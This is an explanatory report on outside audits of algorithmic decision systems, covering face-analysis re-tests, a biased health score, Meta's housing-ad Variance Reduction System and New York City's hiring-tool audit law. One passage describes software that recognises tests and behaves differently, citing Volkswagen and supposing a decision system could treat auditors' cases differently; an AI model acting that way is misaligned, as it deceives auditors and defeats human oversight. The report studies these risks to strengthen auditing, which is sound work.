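About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and limiting the influence of the top 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimated average reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

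Honest reports mattered in Gujarat because the regulator sometimes acted on evidence. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. If the regulator had ignored the reports, the reform might not have reduced pollution.

*Outsider Oversight* uses the Gujarat trial to argue that companies under audit should not choose or pay their auditors. It also cites evidence that car owners avoid strict emissions testers and that, across nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. The evidence for making companies change auditors regularly is mixed, since a new auditor may be tougher but knows less about the client. For AI, the paper suggests that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay. By contrast, HireVue, which sells software for assessing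 job candidates, commissioned an audit of its own product and controlled what the auditor examined.

### Expecting to explain a decision

Laboratory experiments can isolate how people think when they expect to justify a judgment, which field trials cannot do. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this work in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability often fails to improve judgment and can make it worse. The effect depends on whom people must explain themselves to and when they learn that they must do so.

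People tend to move towards their audience's view if they know it. If they learn only after making a decision that they must justify it, they tend to look for arguments in its favour. Lerner and Tetlock conclude that people are most likely to examine their own reasoning critically when they learn beforehand that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and is interested in how people reached their decision.

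In the invented benefits agency, investigators who know the auditors dislike suspended payments might approve doubtful claims to please them. A vendor that first hears of an audit after the software is in use may spend its effort defending the model. The Indonesian villages heard about their audits before they bought gravel, so officials could still change their plans.

Thinking more carefully doesn't always improve judgment. People who expect to justify a prediction can give too much weight to irrelevant details because they try to take everything into account. An investigator who expects an audit might write a longer report on each claim and still be wrong more often.

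People can be held accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Lerner and Tetlock discuss a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw on the tendency to keep investing in a failing product. Participants who expected to be judged on their decision process put less additional money into the product than those who expected to be judged only on the results. Someone who must answer for a bad result has a reason to keep spending in the hope of reversing it.

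In a process audit of the fraud software, auditors might check whether the vendor tested the wage calculation before release and who approved the lower cut-off. In an outcome audit, they would count the payments that the agency stopped without good reason. Reviewing only outcomes could encourage the vendor to defend a failing model, and reviewing only the process could reward good paperwork for a harmful one. These risks are a reason to examine both, but the laboratory findings come largely from short, low-stakes tasks, often with students, and the effects may be weaker in a company where engineers' jobs depend on a product.

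### Whether the results apply to software

A low audit rate can be more effective for software than for roads, because a road audit covers one road but many agencies may use the same decision policy. Suppose that 50 agencies use the vendor's fraud model and each has a 4 per cent chance of an audit, the normal rate in the Indonesian villages. If the audits are independent, there is an 87 per cent chance that auditors visit at least one agency. One finding could then lead to a repair for all 50, provided that they run the same version and the vendor hears about the problem.

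The Brazilian results are a reason for caution. Mayors generally know when they are stealing, and can stop if it becomes too risky. The vendor in the earlier example knew its model counted some wages twice, but many developers will not know about such errors, which are closer to mismanagement than to theft. The experiments on roads and municipal corruption did not directly test whether the prospect of an audit makes people look for flaws they do not know about.

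Software is also easier to change than a road. Olken's engineers could dig up the gravel months later and measure what the village had used. A vendor can replace a model overnight, so an auditor who tests the current version may learn nothing about last month's decisions. Quick repairs help future claimants but do not restore payments that an earlier version stopped.

Frequent changes to a model would complicate the kind of checks that worked in Gujarat, where engineers usually repeated an auditor's measurement about ten days later. If a second software auditor got a different result after ten days, the model might have changed. With a stored copy of the original version and the same inputs, the second auditor could repeat the test far more exactly than anyone can repeat a smoke measurement.

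Behaviour during a test may also differ from that in ordinary use. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the wards as cleaner during inspection periods. It also cites a study in which unannounced visits gave better information about care in nursing homes.

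Software can automate this kind of deception. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, until US regulators exposed the practice in 2015. A decision system could likewise treat an auditor's test cases differently from real ones if it could tell them apart. Auditors can make that harder by sending test cases through the ordinary application channel without warning, and by comparing the results with decisions the system has already made about real people.

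## Commercial systems measured before and after an outside audit

Outsiders have examined a few commercial systems closely enough to show what the developer did after an unfavourable finding. These cases concern software, so they do not rely on analogies with roads or factories. However, the developers were not chosen at random, and a product that improved after an audit might have improved without one.

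### Face analysis after *Gender Shades*

Joy Buolamwini was a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when she found that face-analysis software did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask, as Buolamwini (2019) recalls in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*. She and Timnit Gebru then tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ (a brand of the Chinese company Megvii), that classify faces as male or female. Classifying a face by gender is not itself a decision about a person, but other companies build such products into their own systems.

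The auditors had black-box access. They submitted pictures as any customer could and counted the wrong answers. The test set contained 1,270 faces, all of parliamentarians, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page. Buolamwini and Gebru built it because lighter-skinned men dominated the existing sets. In May 2017 the products misclassified between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, according to the MIT Media Lab. Microsoft's product made no errors on lighter-skinned men, and IBM's misclassified 0.3 per cent of them.

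Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed their method of disclosure from computer security, where researchers warn a company about a flaw before they tell the public. They sent the results to the three companies in December 2017 without naming any company, and made the names public the following February. They named several rivals at once so that each would be reluctant to be the last to improve.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the highest group error rate minus the lowest.

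| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

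In August 2018 all five products made the most errors on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7 to 17.0 per cent, Microsoft's from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent, and Face++'s by 30.4 percentage points. Amazon misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5 per cent, though neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190.

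The two added companies, Amazon and Kairos, are limited as a comparison group because nobody had tested them in 2017. Their 2018 results looked much like the audited companies' 2017 results, but they could have started from a worse position and improved just as fast as the audited companies. The researchers also picked them for particular reasons, Amazon because police used its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. So Kairos knew about the problem and still had a large gap six months after the findings became public.

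Three companies is also a very small sample. If each company had a 50% chance of releasing a much better version within seven months without an audit, there would be a one in eight chance that all three did.

IBM's account further weakens the causal claim. In its response to the study, which Quartz quotes, the company described nine months of work on improvements. That work would have started around May 2017, long before the auditors sent their results. However, both IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. The audit may have sped up work that IBM had already begun.

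A company can also tune its product to the test. The three companies did not have the auditors' images, but the published paper explained how to assemble a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate in the re-test. The rate was lower mainly because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent, which leaves out many of the hard cases. Raji and Buolamwini counted the more likely answer, however low its score. But they left out faces that the software failed to detect, so the fault that Buolamwini had first noticed would not have counted as an error in the re-test.

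### Amazon's objection

Amazon disputed the re-test as soon as it appeared in January 2019. AWS, the company's cloud division, called the paper on its Rekognition product "misleading" in a blog post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. In the post, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted, AWS argued that guessing gender and matching a face to a known person use separate tools, so errors in one are little evidence of errors in the other. Amazon also complained that the paper did not state a confidence threshold, and it said that its own tests of an updated version had found "no difference" in accuracy across ethnicities, as VentureBeat reported.

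Buolamwini answered that any system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, whatever its task. She later told Congress that police could use gender and skin-type classification to pick out people to stop, so it can do damage without identifying anyone. Amazon said police should accept only matches with 99 per cent confidence. But according to Biometric Update, one of its police customers, the Washington County Sheriff's Office, told a reporter, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

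Amazon was right that a 31 per cent error rate in guessing gender does not mean a 31 per cent error rate in matching faces. But the concern about matching proved reasonable for the industry as a whole. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Amazon's third point doesn't contradict the audit, because a newer version could do well even if the one the auditors tested did badly. Outsiders also could not check Amazon's figures.

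Amazon rejected the finding but still improved the product. It changed its sales policy much less. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reports that about 45 researchers signed an open letter asking the company to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Amazon kept selling it to them for more than a year. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial justice, it paused police use for at least a year. IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft repeated that it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. Since the companies acted at the same time, the protests are a likelier trigger than a paper from January 2019, although the audits had given campaigners evidence to cite.

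### Tasks that nobody had audited

A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), tested facial analysis products on several tasks with a different set of images. Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task for which auditors had publicly criticised them. Both had released new versions after that criticism. *Saving Face* suggests that outside audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors examine.

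The improvement in gender classification therefore held on different test images, which is evidence against the suspicion that companies had merely fitted their products to the photographs of parliamentarians. But buyers who read about the repair in 2018 had no basis for assuming that the same company's age estimates or face matching had improved as much. In the deterrence model, a public audit raises the expected cost of the flaw it exposes, but not of other flaws.

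To address its gaps, IBM assembled a large collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The licences allowed reuse of the pictures, but the people in them had not agreed to let their faces be used to train facial recognition.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

American health systems use commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that one widely used score used future healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, partly because they have less access to care, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

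Suppose a programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $10,000 a year. In one group, patients receive $2,500 of care for each chronic illness, so a person with four illnesses qualifies. In another group, patients find it harder to see a doctor and receive only $2,000 of care per illness, so a person needs five. Software that predicts costs perfectly in both groups would still turn away everyone in the second group who has four illnesses. An auditor who only compared predicted costs with actual costs would not detect this disparity.

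Obermeyer's team found the fault because they could compare patients' scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, they calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to build a trial version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the trial version reduced this difference by 84 per cent. The repair changed what the software predicted and did not require a new theory of fairness or less accurate software.

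The case is strong evidence that outsiders can find a serious fault and that a manufacturer can help correct it. But the 84 per cent figure comes from a test on existing records, so it does not show how many health systems switched to a revised score, or whether more Black patients then got a nurse's visit or an earlier appointment. Measuring adoption would require returning to the same health systems and comparing the patients they enrolled before and after the change.

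### Meta's housing advertisements

Advertisers on Facebook choose the audience that may see an ad, and Meta's software then decides which people in that audience do see it. The software can skew who sees the ad by race or sex even if the advertiser does not ask for it. A 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, made Meta change its targeting tools, but outside researchers later found that the replacement still produced biased audiences.

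In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, and a court approved a settlement six days later. Meta agreed to stop using the replacement tool for housing advertisements and to build a system that would reduce disparities in delivery, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The $115,054 penalty was the legal maximum but trivial for Meta. The settlement had force because the court could make Meta change its software and report on the results.

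Meta called its new software the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. Each time Meta shows an advertisement to someone counts as one impression. For each group, VRS compares two shares:

- the eligible ratio, which is the group's share of all advertising impressions that the target audience received over the previous 30 days
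- the delivery ratio, which is the group's share of the impressions for this particular advertisement

The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but women receive 0.62 of the impressions and men 0.38, the variance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12) = 0.12. Meta would have to move 12 per cent of all impressions from women to men to make the ratios match. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

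VRS corrects a gap through the auction in which advertisements compete for each viewer. The advertisement with the highest total value wins, where

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score,

and the estimated action rate is the chance that this viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. VRS multiplies the bid to make a win more or less likely. Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of 2, an action rate of 0.03 and a quality score of 0.01, for a total of 0.07, and a rival scores 0.08. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the housing advertisement reaches 0.10 and wins. The advertiser never learns that VRS changed the bid.

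Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets in January 2023, after Meta had built the system. The targets set the share of housing advertisements that must have a variance below a given limit in each four-month period.

| Limit on variance | Advertisements with at least 300 impressions | Advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
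| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

### The official reviewer and the outside test

Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta pays, checks Meta's reports. It describes itself as an independent reviewer whom Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted. It issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. In one period that began in September, 81.3 per cent of advertisements met the 10 per cent limit for race, against a target of 80.1 per cent, and 58.8 per cent met the 5 per cent limit, against a target of 56.8 per cent. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's figures to the decimal.

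This agreement confirms only Meta's arithmetic, because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and could not check whether Meta had counted the impressions correctly. Guidehouse had no access to internal data and ran no advertisements of its own. It also lacked detailed delivery data for the period, so it supplemented its analysis with an artificial data set that represented ten days of advertising. Meta's settlement did not provide for anyone to repeat the measurements, as engineers did with auditors' measurements in Gujarat. Meta passed narrowly, which could mean either that the system works as intended or that Meta tuned it to stop just above the threshold.

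Imana and colleagues made a second measurement using 36 pairs of identical advertisements, each with a budget of $20 for 24 hours. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing so that VRS would apply. The advertisements were for products such as golf, hair care, university courses and insurance, not housing, because an unlabelled housing advertisement would have broken Meta's rules. The researchers used North Carolina voter records to build audiences with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

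In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10 per cent without VRS and below 10 per cent with it, including 15 pairs where it fell below 5 per cent. There was little variance by sex to correct, because 15 of 18 advertisements were under 5 per cent even without VRS.

Because the two versions ran under the same conditions, this comparison separates the effect of VRS from ordinary changes in Meta's software far better than the face-analysis re-test could. But Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible ratio, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the advertisements with VRS switched on, which makes VRS look closer to its target than an independent baseline might. The raw shares still show the direction of the change clearly. For the hair product, about 60 to 65 per cent of impressions went to Black users without VRS, compared with 43 to 44 per cent under the housing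 label.

In the same experiment, the effect of VRS depended heavily on the legal target, with a large correction only where a court could enforce one. Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement set no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as a job or credit offer, Black users still received 55 to 60 per cent of the impressions, close to the result without VRS. The researchers tested only one advertisement this way, on three audiences, but the company and the system were the same with and without a target.

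### What the target left out

The target was met, but with VRS on, each advertisement reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12 per cent more. In four of six tests with the hair advertisement, both groups being compared saw it less. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, where a company narrows a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

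The settlement permits this because it counts impressions rather than people. If an advertisement appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex receives half the impressions and the variance can be zero. Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead.

The targets also give every advertisement above the minimum size the same weight, however many people see it. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues analysed nearly 33,000 political advertisements with a total of 1.3 billion impressions, assuming that housing advertisements vary in size in a similar way. A target of 81 per cent allows 19 per cent of advertisements to miss the limit. If those were the largest ones, 78.9 per cent of all impressions would go uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta exempted large campaigns, but nobody could have detected such exemptions from the compliance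 figures.

Fairness was possible without these costs. The researchers also split a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and this simple method usually reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal exposure, and an ordinary advertiser rarely knows its audience's race, but Meta could split the budget using the estimates it already makes.

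Court oversight of the settlement was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. It is unclear whether Meta has kept VRS at the same strength since then. The weak correction for jobs and credit is a reason to check, and anyone who can buy advertisements could do so by repeating the paired test. If the old skew in housing returned, that would suggest the correction had depended on the court. EU law also requires audits of very large platforms, but those audits do not enforce the American housing targets.

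### Which audits become public

Audits probably lead to repairs less often than the well-known cases suggest. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that most AI audits are internal and that the public does not always hear of them. One of the successes it cites involves the software Twitter used to crop pictures for previews. Outside researchers and Twitter's own staff found that it favoured white faces, and the company stopped using it for most images. Twitter could do this easily, since it only had to show the whole picture. A company whose main product depended on the faulty software would have had more to lose.

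If auditors examine 100 systems and 20 developers make repairs, one audit in five succeeds. But if all 20 successes and only 10 of the 80 failures become public, a reader will see 30 cases and conclude that two audits in three succeed. The re-test of the face products is less exposed to selective reporting than a collection of success stories, because Raji and Buolamwini reported on every company in the original audit, including IBM, whose product still misclassified one darker-skinned woman in six.

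## New York City's hiring-tool law and other mandatory audits

Making publication compulsory is one way to avoid judging audits by the few that become public. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is an attempt to do this for hiring software. It was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial decision software. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after officials had revised the detailed rules twice.

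### What the law requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion. The tool must be based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined the second condition narrowly. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs the output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

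Two employers can therefore buy the same software and have different duties. Suppose one ranks applicants by weighting the software's score at 40 per cent and work experience at 60 per cent. The law does not apply, because experience counts for more. A second employer also weights the score at 40 per cent, but splits experience into years worked and seniority, at 30 per cent each. The law applies here because the score is the heaviest criterion. An applicant who sees only the job advertisement cannot tell which weighting an employer uses.

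An employer with a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios (each group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group) by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If a tool only scores applicants and leaves the selection to the employer, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises this measure because employers set their own cut-offs. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 14 men and 6 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.06 / 0.14 = 0.43.

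The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, what the tool assesses, and how to ask for an alternative. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the employer has to grant that request only where another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. Other candidates can avoid the tool only by not applying. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law does not specify whether an unaudited tool counts as one violation or one per applicant.

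Local Law 144 sets no passing score for the audit, so an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without violating it. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure could help somebody sue under them. Local Law 144 also places every duty on the employer, mainly because most vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction, even though the vendor trained the model and could repair it.

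The law relies on publicity to discourage the use of biased hiring tools. In theory, job seekers will avoid employers that use them, and employers will buy fairer tools to protect their reputations and avoid federal investigations.

### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the documents. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, along with their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers then checked what the students collected.

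The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The documents were hard to find. Some employers put them in a website's footer and others put them among general questions about careers, and the students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. They did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

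The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might also still be looking for an auditor, have withheld a bad result, or never have heard of the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing document is a violation. Only the employers know whether the law applies to them, so researchers can count those that comply but not those that violate it.

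The consumer group Consumer Reports helped the researchers email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company wrote that it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This is one of the few signs that the law changed how anybody hires, but it doesn't show that the company's hiring became fairer, because nobody measured the human decisions that replaced the tools.

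The published results looked favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8 across 13 distinct reports. But employers had a reason to publish good results and withhold bad ones. One employer had taken down its report before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not respond to the researchers, so it is unknown why it removed the report. It may have stopped using the tool.

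Under the deterrence model, withholding a bad result can be cheaper than publishing it. Suppose an employer's audit shows a ratio of 0.6, and publishing it would raise the chance of a $5 million lawsuit by two percentage points. The expected cost of publishing is then $100,000. Withholding the report for a year could lead to a fine of at most $547,500, if the city counts one violation per day. If the chance of being fined is 5 per cent, the expected fine is about $27,000. Publishing would be cheaper only if the city caught more than 18 per cent of such employers and fined each of them the maximum.

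### The auditors' experience

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists for *Auditing Work* (2024) in the months after the law took effect. They conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. For example, the definition excludes a scoring formula whose weights a person sets by hand, even if that person chose the weights to discriminate.

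Auditors also had great difficulty getting data. The employer hires the auditor, but the vendor usually holds the model and its training data, and the law does not require the vendor to share anything. The interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor, because the law does not clearly define independence.

In nine of the interviews, auditors described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address because their clients cared about it. The city had set no pass mark, but client demand made the rule an informal one. Federal agencies are now retreating from the rule, which may make a low ratio less risky to publish.

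The interviews also give a reason to distrust favorable published results. Auditors told Wright and colleagues that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. This evidence comes from people who sell audits, and some of the auditors the researchers approached declined to take part. It makes selective publication likely but doesn't show how common it is.

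### 116 audits in 44 reports

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, tried to collect every audit published under the law by early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published an audit. An industry survey found that more than 98 per cent of these companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

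In this larger collection, 53 per cent of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The earlier study found only nine low ratios among 386, but it counted individual ratios rather than whole audits. A full audit has ratios for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and fourteen combinations. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, 46 per cent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a selection or scoring rate below four-fifths of the white rate. The rest followed no clear pattern.

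About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16 per cent used test data, which the law allows when an employer has too few real records, and the source of the rest was unclear. Some of the test data could not show how a tool treats real applicants. One auditor used randomly generated applicant scores, and another used data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

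Real records have a different weakness, because the law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. A company's published audit may therefore contain few or none of its own decisions. Gerchick and colleagues think reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably share some results. Pooling gives larger samples, but it can hide a problem at one company. If three employers each select 40 per cent of both women and men, and a fourth selects 20 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the pooled rates for groups of equal size are 35 per cent for women and 40 per cent for men. The pooled impact ratio is 0.875, although the fourth employer's is 0.5.

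Some companies overstated what these audits had found. One published dashboard coloured every result green, although the audit had used only test data. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even though it did not know the sex or race of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. A company that uses such a result to claim its tool is fair comes close to audit washing, the use of a weak audit as proof that a system is sound.

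### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Job seekers do not have to state their sex or race. In 83 per cent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. Auditors leave these people out of the impact ratio, which can greatly change the result.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42, so the impact ratio is 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold. But the tool also rejected 40 applicants whose sex nobody recorded, and the true ratio depends on how many of them were women.

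| The 40 rejected applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the audit | 50/100 = 0.50 | 42/100 = 0.42 | 0.84 |
| All women | 50/100 = 0.50 | 42/140 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 20 women and 20 men | 50/120 = 0.42 | 42/120 = 0.35 | 0.84 |
| All men | 50/140 = 0.36 | 42/100 = 0.42 | 1.00 |

In the last case, women become the most selected group, and the men's impact ratio is 0.85. Far fewer than 40 applicants of unknown sex could reverse the finding. If there were only six, all of them women the tool had rejected, the women's selection rate would be 42/106 and their impact ratio would fall to 0.79.

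Readers of a published audit know even less than this, because the law makes employers report how many applicants were left out but not how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated the widest possible range for each group. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected a, and x applicants have no recorded group, then

a / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a + x) / (n + x).

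The women's selection rate in the example could be anywhere from 42/140 = 0.30 to 82/140 = 0.59. If the men's rate stays at 0.50, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.17. The range would narrow if the auditor also reported how many of the 40 the tool had selected. If it had selected none, the ratio's upper limit would drop to 0.84.

When the researchers applied this method to the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, they found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case where everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. If people with missing data had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share would be 28 per cent, though the researchers doubt that the two mixes are so similar. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools discriminate. The calculations show that an auditor who reports a ratio of 0.84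 but leaves out a large share of applicants has not established that the ratio for all applicants was above 0.8.

The law creates another gap by letting auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids unreliable ratios based on a handful of people, but employers often report nothing about Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. A tool could reject nearly all of these applicants every year without this appearing in any published ratio.

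### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 helpline, posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the DCWP. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and conducted some of the audits that Gerchick's team criticised.

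Real complaints were extremely rare. The law depended on complaints from people who seldom know a tool has scored them, and misrouted calls made this weakness worse. If real callers were misrouted as often as the auditors were, only one complaint in four would have arrived.

The DCWP had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. One company may have had several of these, but the gap still suggests that DCWP staff had not looked closely. They had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

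The city had taken the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so every company on the list had published something. Neither review included employers that used a covered tool but posted nothing, so an employer could attract more scrutiny by publishing a flawed audit than by publishing none.

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. But under null compliance, there would be little evidence of violations even if most employers were breaking the law. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office, monitor whether companies repeat their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

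The agency refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than most of the promises, because better call handling helps only applicants who already suspect a violation, and few do. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement.

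DLA Piper expects more investigations and larger fines, though it sells compliance advice and so has an interest in predicting them. There was little enforcement before the review. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions when they published in 2025, and the Comptroller described such actions as rare. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

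Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in a discriminatory way and required them to give notice when they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer can break the Illinois law through its tool's effect on applicants, whereas Local Law 144 penalises only a missing audit, publication or notice.

### Yearly audits of large platforms in the European Union

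The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires yearly audits, but its auditors must judge whether a company meets its obligations under the act. Article 37 applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an independent auditor at its own expense, as Google (2025) notes in its response to an audit. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the company publishes a report on how it will carry them out.

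The obligations include clear terms of service, a way to report illegal content, regular transparency reports, and an assessment of the platform's risks to society. Most of them concern procedures, so an auditor could confirm that a company has a working complaints form without learning how often its software removes lawful posts.

Zornetta (2026) calls the audits one of the act's most significant innovations because outsiders previously had no way to verify what platforms disclosed. Critics had long regarded transparency reports as public relations. An audit can improve on those reports only if the auditor applies an outside standard, but DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes compliance benchmarks that platforms set for themselves. The privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission required had the same weakness.

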